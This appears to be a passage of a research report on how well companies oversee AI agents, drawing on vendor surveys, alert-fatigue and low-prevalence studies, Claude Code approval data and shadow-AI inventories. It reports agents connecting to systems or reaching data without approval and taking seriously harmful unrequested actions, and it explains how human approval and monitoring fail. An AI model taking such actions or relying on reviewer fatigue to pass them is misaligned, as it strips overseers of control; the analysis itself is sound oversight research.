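Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems, sponsored a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% therefore claimed visibility without being able to see and audit every action.

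The wholesaler might know that its agent can open the customer database, yet have no record that ties a particular edit to the agent. Its managers would then honestly answer yes to the broad question and no to the narrow one, though only the narrow question matters for the investigation three weeks later.

The 49% is hard to interpret. A company that records 99% of what its agents do should answer no, because the question is about "every action". But a company that stores every action and never reads any could truthfully answer yes, because the question is only about whether it can audit them. The 49% is therefore closer to a measure of recording and retrieval than of review.

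Zorz reports that 70% of respondents nevertheless let AI decide and act on its own in cases where a person had to approve a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports problems that respondents had noticed in the past year. In 26% of organizations, an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval. In 24%, AI had reached data that it should not have, and the same share reported an unauthorized action. The half of respondents who can't see every action may have had more of these problems than they noticed.

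An earlier survey got almost the same result as Illumio's narrow question. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* reports that 52% of companies could track and audit all the data that their agents used or shared. The figure appears to come from SailPoint, which sells identity security software. TechRadar's *Love and hate*, which covers SailPoint's survey of 353 IT professionals, also reports that nearly half of IT teams don't fully know what their agents access each day.

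Netskope (2026), another security company, asked a still broader question and got a much lower figure. Only 6% of respondents claimed to see the full scope of their organization's "AI pipeline," and the other 94% reported gaps. Someone with complete logs of the company's own agents could still have reported gaps, because a pipeline could include every chatbot that an employee opens in a browser, and 88% of respondents could not tell personal AI accounts from corporate ones.

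Netskope also reports that 91% of organizations learn what an agent did only afterward. This would be true of any company that relies on logs, including one whose staff review every action within the hour. It would be a serious problem only for actions that can't be reversed or agents whose work people should approve beforehand. Netskope's respondents have given agents permission to make changes in collaboration tools (53%), email (40%), code repositories (25%) and the systems that manage identities and logins (8%). A faulty edit to a shared document is easy to undo, but an agent that changes who can log in could give an attacker access within seconds.

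### Agents that nobody listed

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 68% of survey respondents had high confidence in their visibility into agents, while 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. At least half must have given both answers. IT Brief's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) reports that Token Security sponsored the survey of 418 IT and security professionals.

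These respondents do not necessarily overrate what they can see. A company finds unknown agents by searching for them, so one that has just finished a search has some reason for confidence. A company that never searched would have discovered none. The headlines also went further than the survey question, because an agent that a company has discovered is no longer unknown. Only automatically recorded data can show how many agents a confident respondent has overlooked.

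Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 750 technology executives and practitioners in the United States and Britain in December 2025 to estimate how many agents are unmonitored. Gravitee (2026) announced that 47% of agents are "not actively monitored and not secured." CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) gives an average of 53%. The two figures add up to 100%, so someone may have confused the monitored share with the unmonitored one. Gravitee's own announcement deserves more weight, but both figures are close to half.

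Gravitee's more widely quoted claim, that 1.5 million agents are at risk, is much weaker. According to CSO Online, Gravitee multiplied the respondents' average of 36.9 agents by the 85,250 businesses with at least 250 employees in the two countries, which gives 3.1 million agents, and took 47% of that total. This assumes that a typical large business has as many agents as the respondents' companies. If people at companies with many agents were more likely to take part, the total is too high.

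The calculation also treats an average across companies as a share of all agents. If one company monitors all of its 10 agents and another monitors none of its 190, the average unmonitored share is 50%, but 95% of the agents are unmonitored. Combining monitoring with security adds more uncertainty, because a company could log everything an agent does and still give it far too much access.

### Who is responsible, and who could prove it

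Recording an agent's actions does little good if nobody is responsible for reviewing them. Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for monitoring IT systems, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports that 38% said their organization had not clearly defined who owns and is accountable for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main challenge in monitoring AI was that a different team was responsible for it.

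Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, points out that if an agent made too many requests to an internal system, for example, engineers would see a performance fault, while the security team would see something like an attack. In the wholesaler's case there would be no technical fault, so neither team would have a reason to look. The sales department might be the only one able to recognize the wrong address.

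Before a company can assign responsibility for an incident, it has to establish that an agent was involved. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a February 2026 Arkose Labs survey of 300 enterprise leaders, in which only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. The wholesaler's employee faces a similar task in telling the agent's edits from those of a clerk and two scripts. However, Arkose sells protection against fraud and malicious bots, and the respondents may have had outsiders' agents in mind, which are much harder to trace than a company's own. The figure also excludes respondents who were only somewhat confident.

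In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise*, published in January 2026, 21% of 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries said their organization had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte says the others lack, for example, clear limits on which decisions agents may make alone, real-time monitoring that flags anomalies, and audit trails of the full chain of actions. The question covered governance as a whole, and a company could have excellent audit trails without calling its governance mature, so the 21% is not an estimate of how many companies keep good records. All the respondents were directly involved in their organization's AI program, so they know the subject better than most managers but also have a stake in how well the program appears to be going.

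### Plans that depend on reviewers

Companies rely on people to supervise agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Token Security, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and have a person review higher-risk actions. Another 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% run agents fully autonomously. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% require a person's approval and 24% require a log entry, but only 11% block the action automatically.

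Approvals and log entries take reviewers' time. Automatic blocking takes very little unless the software blocks something useful and an employee has to fix the problem.

Illumio's respondents had similar preferences. Zorz reports that when they named their two main controls for AI, human oversight was near the top, along with instructions built into the AI and containment from outside. An explicit definition of what an agent may do came last, at 25%. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, thinks companies intend to tighten an agent's permissions once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." Illumio would benefit if more companies set such limits, but the case for them is consistent with the workload calculations, since an agent that can do less gives reviewers less to check.

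In Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent*, 81% of IT and security leaders said that agents add to the time their staff spend on manual auditing and monitoring, and 86% expected agents to outpace their company's safeguards within a year. Rubrik sells data backup and recovery software. Among Splunk's respondents, engineers call the time they spend double-checking an agent's reasoning the "verification tax." Most of them still found agents worth having, and 86% said that AI had helped them detect problems faster.

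Keeping records may also cost more than the price of storage suggests. According to Pogorelec, 57% of the organizations in Splunk's survey spend more on monitoring their infrastructure than on the infrastructure itself, and half received an unexpected bill for telemetry in 2026. These costs cover all monitoring, not only that of agents. A company facing them is more likely to cut what it records than to add the full history of every agent's work.

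### Whether companies could pass an audit

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (February 2026) reports on a survey for the identity software company Strata, in which 84% of organizations had doubts about passing a compliance audit of their agents' behavior or access rights. Their reasons may differ. One company might have no logs, while another has good logs but can't explain why 12 agents share an account. Some may not know what an auditor would ask, since audits of agents are new.

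These doubts come from the organizations that auditors would examine, so they don't show whether auditors have the skills to examine agents. In the UK survey, DSIT and Home Office found that 18% of businesses had carried out a cybersecurity vulnerability audit in the past year, which audits of agents could build on. Of these businesses, 39% used only outside auditors, 28% used only their own staff and 28% used both. About one business in ten therefore had employees who had recently done such an audit.

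The audits' coverage is less encouraging, because an auditor could check the three most common items from documents and interviews without opening a log. Those items were whether the business had a cybersecurity strategy (77%), whether all board members took part in cybersecurity discussions (65%) and whether cybersecurity was part of the wider governance structure (62%). The wholesaler could pass all three checks while its agent, clerk and scripts still shared one account.

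### How the question changes the answer

The share of companies that appear to have their agents under control ranges from 84% to 6%, depending on the question.

| What respondents claimed | Share | Sponsor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% | Illumio | Zorz |
| High confidence in their visibility into agents | 68% | Token Security | Cloud Security Alliance |
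| Ability to monitor effectively for AI hallucinations | 58% | Splunk | Palmer |
| Ability to track and audit all data that agents use or share | 52% | Apparently SailPoint | Help Net Security |
| Ability to see and audit every agent action | 49% | Illumio | Zorz |
| Being very confident of proving that an agent caused an incident | 26% | Arkose Labs | Stojan |
| A mature governance model for agents | 21% | Deloitte | Deloitte |
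| A view of the full scope of the AI pipeline | 6% | Netskope | Netskope |

Respondents are generally less likely to claim a capability when the question is more specific or the standard is higher. Some of the differences arise because the surveys reached different people, but Illumio asked the same respondents both questions, so that can't explain the gap between 84% and 49%. Sampling error is small by comparison; it would be about three percentage points in a random sample of 1,100 people.

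Journalists add to the confusion by paraphrasing the same survey result differently. Palmer writes that 58% of Splunk's respondents can effectively monitor for potential hallucinations (cases where a model makes something up), while Pogorelec writes that 58% can reliably catch them. The second claim is much stronger, because a team can monitor for hallucinations and still miss most of them.

The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and 87% said that their organization needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). A high share was likely, because few managers would say that their controls need no improvement. The share was 90% at companies with up to $5 billion in revenue and 70% at larger ones. The largest companies may have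 better controls, or they may only be more satisfied with them.

More than half of the same respondents said that their AI can act without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. But the survey included robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed steps such as copying invoice data. Companies have long run this software without checking each step, so the result doesn't measure how many companies leave agents unsupervised.

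Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to make sure of it. At least 61% were therefore confident without having done that work, and had no good way of knowing whether they were right.

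Nearly all the sponsors sell something that a worried company might buy. They choose the questions and decide which answers go in the headline, so they can get a worrying result without falsifying anything. Respondents have the opposite incentive, since admitting that they can't see what their agents do reflects badly on their work. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out, so the 49% could be well above or below the true share.

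Survey answers about specific events are harder to distort than answers about a company's abilities. A manager can sincerely overestimate how much the company sees of what its agents do, but is less likely to misremember whether an agent deleted a database. Answers about events still depend on monitoring, because a company that keeps no logs can truthfully report that it knows of no incidents even if some have occurred.

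## Studies of people handling alerts and approvals

Surveys record how many analysts a company employs and what they believe they can see, but they can't measure how often an analyst who opens an alert judges it correctly. To find that out, researchers have to test people on alerts, images or commands with known correct answers. Most such experiments have tested security analysts, radiologists or students, but a large one in 2026 tested people supervising an AI agent.

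### How alert fatigue develops

Alert fatigue begins with a large number of alerts, nearly all of them harmless. An analyst who has closed fifty harmless alerts in a row expects the next one to be harmless too. She wants stronger evidence before she calls an alert real, or spends less time looking for that evidence, and eventually she closes a real one.

Psychologists study part of this process as the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a founding experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target that was present 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. Participants missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively. In the 200-agent example, only 0.94% of the detector's alerts were real. If the reviewers also missed 30% of the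 real alerts, they would catch six or seven of the day's ten harmful actions instead of nine or ten.

Experts at work show the same effect. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session, with half of them showing cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the study, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session.

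People seem to miss rare targets more because they become less willing to report them than because they see them less well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other items, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before reporting a target. When targets were rare, the criterion moved by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent", while sensitivity hardly changed. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which may indicate publication bias.

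The shift was also larger in experiments where participants learned after every answer whether they were right. Security analysts seldom get such feedback, so Caruso and colleagues warn that the effect may be smaller in many workplaces than in the laboratory.

The least certain step is that reviewers dismiss items more quickly when problems are rare. People searching a picture give up sooner when targets are rare. But in *No stone unturned* (2026), participants had to rotate virtual cubes to find a letter on one side, and they missed more of the rare targets without searching any faster. Reviewing a log, where a person opens records and compares them, is arguably more like turning cubes than searching a picture. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) offers another explanation, that people's attention drifts more often when there is little to find. Steady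 review times therefore don't show that reviewers are still paying attention.

Some kinds of target can be far rarer than targets in general. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches in a phone game about airport baggage and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. Someone reviewing agents might see a real alert every other day but a wrong delivery address only once a year.

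### Security analysts at work

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed SOC staff for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* and found that the staff did not regard false positives as a major problem, although researchers had long assumed they were the main burden on SOCs. Managers and analysts disagreed about what was wrong, as they still do in the SANS surveys.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners, then interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centers, five of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate.

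The interviews suggest that part of the disagreement is over what counts as a false alarm. Analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened, from "benign triggers", where the tool correctly found what it was designed to detect but the cause was legitimate. One analyst's customer sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name. That is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale raised an alert. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because they would then miss a real attack.

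Both kinds are false positives because the event is harmless. An engineer can fix a faulty rule, but an analyst has to know the business to recognize a benign trigger. Analysts at one SOC investigated a flood of unusual network traffic before they learned that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. Alerts about agents would often be benign triggers too. For example, an agent that deletes 400 customer records looks alarming until the reviewer learns that a manager asked it to remove duplicates.

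Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from one SOC over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day. They attributed most of the alerts to benign triggers, according to Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*

In April 2025, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations center six cases built from alerts the center had received weeks earlier. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools to decide whether the alert in each case was real and explain why.

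The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 answers, or 83%, but gave a correct explanation in only 22. The 83% is less impressive than it looks because four of the six cases were false positives, so an analyst who dismissed every case would have scored 67%. On the two real threats, the analysts were right in 19 of 24 answers.

Two of the harmless cases help show why the analysts' explanations were poor. All 12 analysts recognized a scheduled security scan, and eight explained it correctly, mostly because the company's asset database identified the machine that ran it. In the other case, a software developer's permitted activity had set off the alerts. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed them, but only one could say why, and some said the activity just felt normal.

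Analysts often complained of missing information, although nearly everything they wanted was in the logs or the asset database. One analyst finished in 18 minutes and was highly confident, but had not looked at the alerts' detailed fields. Another, with more than ten years of IT experience, gave some of the weakest explanations.

A company could therefore pass every test of recording and retrieval and still have reviewers who can't find the relevant entry in five minutes. An auditor who later asked why an analyst had closed an alert would often get no useful answer. But the study was small, and a 30-minute exercise can't measure the fatigue of a long shift.

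Few studies have examined whether analysts can explain their decisions correctly. Moosmann and colleagues searched the literature and found 257 potentially relevant documents but only one earlier study of this question, which had four participants. Far more research covers software that reduces analysts' workload. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews 119 publications on AI systems that filter, rank, link and explain alerts before an analyst sees them.

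### An experiment on false positives

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked 52 volunteers at a US university to act as junior analysts and decide which of 50 alerts to pass to a senior colleague. Each alert reported that one user had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. An attacker might have stolen the password, or the user might have been on a virtual private network, which can make a login appear to come from elsewhere. Half of the alerts were false positives for one group, and 86% were for the other.

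| Result | 50% false positives | 86% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Real alerts passed on (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Share of passed-on alerts that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions overall (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alert (mean) | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The difference in detection was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that false positives do no harm, because the second group saw only seven real alerts, so each miss lowered a participant's score by 14 percentage points. The 86% false positive share was also much lower than the 99% in the agent example. Layman and Roden note that an earlier experiment with malicious emails found worse detection only when about 99% of the messages were harmless.

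The fall from 80% to 33% is mostly the base-rate effect again. Judging from the averages, participants wrongly passed on about 28% of the harmless alerts in the first group and 23% in the second, so the second group was no worse at recognizing them. But it had 43 harmless alerts to misjudge, against 25 in the first group, and few real ones to offset the mistakes.

The effect on time is more worrying for a team with a fixed number of reviewers. A reviewer who takes 21.4 seconds per alert instead of 15.6 gets through 27% fewer alerts an hour. In the formula V × L ≤ C, false positives therefore raise both V, the number of items, and L, the time each one takes. Layman and Roden's participants slowed down, perhaps because they hadn't seen enough real alerts to recognize one. They worked for less than an hour, and some of them might have started to rush after a week.

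Planting known errors, recommended alongside the workload calculations as a way to test reviewers, may also help them find real errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary displays and gave feedback on the planted ones, participants found more of the real targets. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. In earlier experiments, several simpler remedies, such as making people wait before answering or showing half the display at a time, had failed to remove the tendency to miss rare targets.

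Planting targets also has drawbacks. In one of the experiments in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, added targets helped participants find more tumors but nearly tripled their false alarm rate, to about 20%. Becker and colleagues found that planting helped mostly with targets that resembled the planted ones. If the wholesaler planted wrong addresses, its staff would probably get better at spotting wrong addresses, but perhaps not unauthorized refunds.

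### How often people approve an agent's actions

The best data on people supervising agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Users were much more critical of Claude's plans for whole tasks, and rejected 39% of them.

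Many users also reduce the number of requests they get. As of June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any code to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% covers only the requests that users still saw, so it understates how much the agent did without anyone's objection.

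*Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of Anthropic's study of autonomy in practice, reports that new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises above 40% as users gain experience. The Decoder reports the higher level for users with roughly 750 sessions. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

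Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but users who no longer get approval requests can object only by interrupting, so some interruptions may just replace rejections. Anthropic also acknowledges that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences. The figures only count users' actions, so they can't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

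### A dangerous command among routine ones

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with alert fatigue, but testers who click quickly also get through more requests, so those who reached 50 may have been careless from the start.

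The 13.6% rate is probably lower than it would be for developers working on their own code, because the testers had no data to lose and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment mattered. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome a low figure, since it published the result while replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if the real rate were three times as high, most dangerous commands would still get through.

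Manual approval also fails to stop some seriously harmful actions outside the laboratory. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users choose between the two modes, possibly according to the task, so the difference doesn't measure how much worse people are than the automated check at stopping such actions.

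### From security alerts to agent logs

Agent logs have some advantages over security alerts. A reviewer can read a plain-language account of what the agent did, and software can group its actions by task and put the original request beside them. Moosmann and colleagues' analysts explained an alert best when a database showed them its cause. Similarly, the customer's email could show a reviewer why an agent changed an address. The high rejection rate for plans is also encouraging because it suggests that people engage more when they judge a whole task than when they judge a single command. But users may reject plans only because they would have done the work differently.

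Agents' mistakes can be harder to recognize, however. Someone using a stolen password may log in from an unlikely country, but an agent that makes a mistake uses its own account and takes a permitted action for an apparently sensible reason. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked Claude to "cancel my job", and Claude tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have been someone else's. The wholesaler's agent made the same kind of mistake with two similar customer names.

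A fluent explanation may make such an action more convincing. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automated checker so that they can't lead the checker to a bad decision. Human reviewers usually read those messages and often have little else to base a decision on.

Agents' work is also more varied than most security alerts, so reviewers have fewer chances to learn what each kind of error looks like. Knowledge of the business may partly make up for this. Layman and Roden cite an experiment in which knowing the specific network helped people judge alerts more than general security expertise did. An employee in the wholesaler's sales department could therefore review address changes better than a trained security analyst, though she is just as likely to tire of reviewing them.

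Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that people who are constantly asked for approval can start giving it out of habit, and that checks should come before actions that are serious, uncertain or hard to undo. Of the 63 public documents on agents that they examined, 37 clearly described how a system records its activity, but only six clearly described where a person or rule can stop it. They had no data on users, so their argument about habit rests on earlier research. Fewer, better-placed requests would also mean that harmful actions make up a larger share of what a reviewer sees. Based on the research on low prevalence, this should help reviewers catch them.

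### When frequent approval is reasonable

A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are careless. If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, as in the agent example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them. If Claude Code's actions were harmful at that rate, its users would be rejecting 300 times as many actions as were harmful, presumably mostly because they wanted something done differently.

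Close checking may not be worth the time either. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a careful reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action would work for 83 hours to find one. If that action would take an hour to repair, the company is better off approving everything and fixing the damage afterward. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of harmful actions would need about 610 hours to find one, so checking would make sense only when the harm is severe. Programmers can undo many of an agent's changes with version control, so quick approval is more sensible for them than for someone who approves payments.

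The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether reviewers have good reason to trust an agent or just aren't paying attention. Two reviewers may each approve 97% of an agent's actions. If one spends two seconds on every request, while the other spends two seconds on a file search and a minute on a deletion, only the second is exercising judgment. A deployer could look for this difference in its logs by checking whether reviewers spend more time, open more records and reject more requests when the action is riskier. But people can miss rare targets even when they don't hurry, so the deployer would also need to check these measures against actual errors.

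If a random sample of approved actions contains almost no harmful ones, trust in the agent was justified, whether or not the reviewers were paying attention. When harm is as rare as in the example, the deployer can find out sooner how well reviewers catch errors by planting some. About 30 would be enough to distinguish a team that catches half of them from one that catches one in seven. The deployer would have to spread them over months, as Evans and colleagues did with their breast scans, because reviewers who see an error every hour will look harder than they normally do.

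## Inventories and usage data on software and agents

Reviewers can check only the actions that appear in a log, and a company collects logs only from software it knows about. If a salesperson connects an AI agent to her work email without telling anyone, nobody will review what it does, and her managers can't report it in a survey. Companies that sell sign-on services or software for tracking subscriptions have better data than surveys provide, since their products record which applications employees buy, open or connect.

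### How software arrives without approval

Employees can subscribe to an online service with a credit card and claim the cost back. According to Zylo (2026), which sells software for tracking subscriptions, employees now expense ChatGPT more than any other application, and spending on expensed applications rose 267% in a year. Free accounts leave no expense claim, and opening one takes only a work email address or a Google sign-in. Browser extensions are just as easy to install, and many can read any page the employee has open, including customer database records. Akamai (2026) lists extensions that "go unnoticed in most organizations" among the five main AI risks for companies.

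Agents often get access through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in another without the user's password. When the salesperson clicks "Connect" in the agent's settings, her email service prompts her to sign in and lists the requested permissions, such as reading and sending messages. If she agrees, the email service issues a token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. The agent can then work while she is asleep, and sometimes after she changes her password, until the token expires or someone revokes it. Attackers have used such connections to steal data from many companies.

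An agent can also arrive inside software that a company approved years ago. If the provider of a customer database adds an agent in a routine update, the company's list of applications doesn't change.

No single data source covers all these routes. Expense records miss free accounts. Browser data includes them but may miss an agent that runs on its provider's servers. The email service's list of connected applications should include that agent, but not an extension that reads the screen.

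### How many applications companies have

Vendors have measured SaaS sprawl for years, but their totals differ widely. Torii's *The SaaS Benchmark Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of 831 applications per organization, while Zylo's *The 2026 SaaS Management Index* (2026) gives 305. Okta, whose service lets employees sign in to many applications with one account, counted 101 per customer in its 2025 report, according to SC Media. BetterCloud (2026) surveyed 525 IT and security staff instead of counting applications automatically. It reports an average of 27 AI-powered applications, about 22% of the total, which implies a total of about 123.

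| Source | Average per organization | What it counts | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torii | 831 | Applications found through browser activity, sign-ups and use, as well as purchases | Torii's customers |
| Zylo | 305 (median 240) | Applications found in spending, license and usage data | Customers with 40 million licenses and $75 billion in spending |
| BetterCloud | About 123 | Applications that IT and security staff report | 525 survey respondents |
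| Okta | 101 | Applications that customers connect to Okta | Okta's customers |

Torii argues that most benchmarks are too low because they count only applications that went through purchasing. Company size doesn't explain the gap between Torii's count and Zylo's. Zylo's median customer spends $20.6 million a year on SaaS, so its customers are mostly large, and Torii's large customers average 2,191 applications. The two counts may therefore differ by a factor of seven for companies of similar size.

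The lower counts are close to the number of applications that companies have approved. Torii found that companies had formally approved 15.5% of their applications, or about 129 of the 831, which is close to BetterCloud's 123 and Okta's 101. The samples are different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it could also be because IT staff mostly report and connect the applications they have approved.

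Torii's total also overstates how much software is in use. It includes applications that companies have blocked (17.1%) and probably many that someone tried once. Unused applications produce no actions to review, although a forgotten connection may still have access to data. These vendors' customers are also not typical, since a company that pays for an inventory may have an unusually large problem or manage its software unusually well.

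IT departments own 13% of the applications in Zylo's data and control 15% of the spending, according to Wood's *2026 Data Shows the Decentralization of SaaS Purchasing Continues* (2021, updated by Zylo in April 2026). Employees bought another 34% of applications themselves, though these account for only 4% of spending. Other departments own the remaining half or so. Wood notes that decentralized purchasing isn't necessarily bad, since it lets people choose the tools they need. The 13% is not the share of applications with usable logs, because the security team may approve and monitor an application that the marketing department owns.

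The vendors' figures for "shadow IT," software outside the IT department's control, aren't comparable either. chiefmartec's *Visible and invisible tech stacks* explains that Zylo's 34% covers applications that employees expense. Torii gets 61.3% by counting anything employees use without review, including free accounts.

A software inventory goes out of date quickly. Zylo found that large enterprises add an average of 21 applications a month, or about 250 a year, while the total stays nearly flat because others disappear. An auditor who compares this year's software with last year's list could find hundreds of differences even if the totals match.

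### Where the 80% figure for AI tools comes from

*Almost all AI tools are now running with no oversight from IT* (Cawley, 2026) and *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) both reported in September 2026 that four in five AI tools run without IT oversight. The figure comes from Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* (2026). Reco, which sells AI security software, published it in late August.

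*Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on data that Reco's product recorded at 62 large enterprises in finance, healthcare, retail and consumer goods, and telecommunications. IT or security staff had approved only 20% of AI tools, compared with 79% of all third-party applications. The 79% is five times Torii's approval rate, perhaps because large companies in regulated industries check software more carefully. The contrast within Reco's data is more informative, because it suggests that even companies that control ordinary software well have lost track of AI tools.

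However, Reco measured approval, and "oversight" is a broader term. A company may collect logs from a tool it hasn't approved, and may never read the logs of one it has. The figure also counts each tool once, however many people use it. If 5,000 employees use one approved assistant and ten employees use each of four unapproved extensions, 80% of the company's AI tools are unapproved, but they account for less than 1% of users.

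"AI tools" is also a broader category than agents. According to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* (2026), Reco included Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which connect AI models to data and other software, and browser extensions. Some of these tools only summarize a web page or check grammar.

Reco's other widely quoted figure is 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-sized companies. The rate can be this high without any one company having hundreds of tools. A firm with 25 employees and ten unapproved tools, for example, would have a rate of 400. Ten would not be surprising, since Stojan cites a Check Point report in which organizations used an average of ten AI applications a month. It is unclear how Reco calculated its figure, because the sample Lagonsin describes includes only large enterprises.

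Torii's data supports the main finding. Of the 50 most common unapproved applications, 26 were products built around AI, and Torii's customers began using 694 new ones in 2025. Torii also sells software that would help with this problem, but it used a different method and studied different customers.

Reco separately examined 500 MCP servers to see how much damage such tools could do. Half could run commands on the computer where they were installed. According to Reco, 62% could read files and connect to the internet, and only two in five could do all three. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) instead gives 62% as the share that could do all three. Reco took the servers from a public registry, so the results show what employees could install, not what they have installed.

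Whether a tool is approved is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. An approved agent that issues refunds can do more harm than an unapproved one that makes pictures for presentations. A company that doesn't have time to check everything could start with the tools that have access to money, customer records or email. Reco suggests prioritizing OAuth connections with 60 or more days of activity, which at least leaves forgotten experiments until last.

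### What known services record

Once a company knows about an agent, its records of the agent's work depend on the services where the agent works. For example, companies use Microsoft for email and documents, Salesforce for customer records, and GitLab for program code. All three log agents' work, but in different ways.

Microsoft automatically records who used its AI assistant, Copilot, when they used it, and which files or emails Copilot accessed. Entries can also show whether Copilot read, created or modified a file, and which agent took part. The entries identify the user's request by a number and don't include its text. In Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents, Microsoft also logs when someone creates, changes, publishes or deletes an agent. It stores the text of conversations separately and doesn't log activity in some channels. An administrator can turn off the audit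 logs or set the retention period for conversation text to zero days.

Documentation may not reveal every gap in logging. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) describes a practitioner's test of the logs of administrators' actions, such as deploying or removing an agent. The test found entries only for agents built in Copilot Studio, so a company that relied on these logs to learn about new agents could miss the others.

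GitLab's *Audit AI events* describes a more convenient format for review, which groups events by agent session and lists them in order so that a reviewer can follow a whole task. Salesforce has a similar feature for agents built with its Agentforce product. The feature captures events down to each turn of a conversation, according to Demand Gen Report's *Salesforce Adds Deep Observability to Agentforce 360 Platform* (2025). Salesforce also promotes a separate product, Event Monitoring, for tracking what agents and bots do across its platform.

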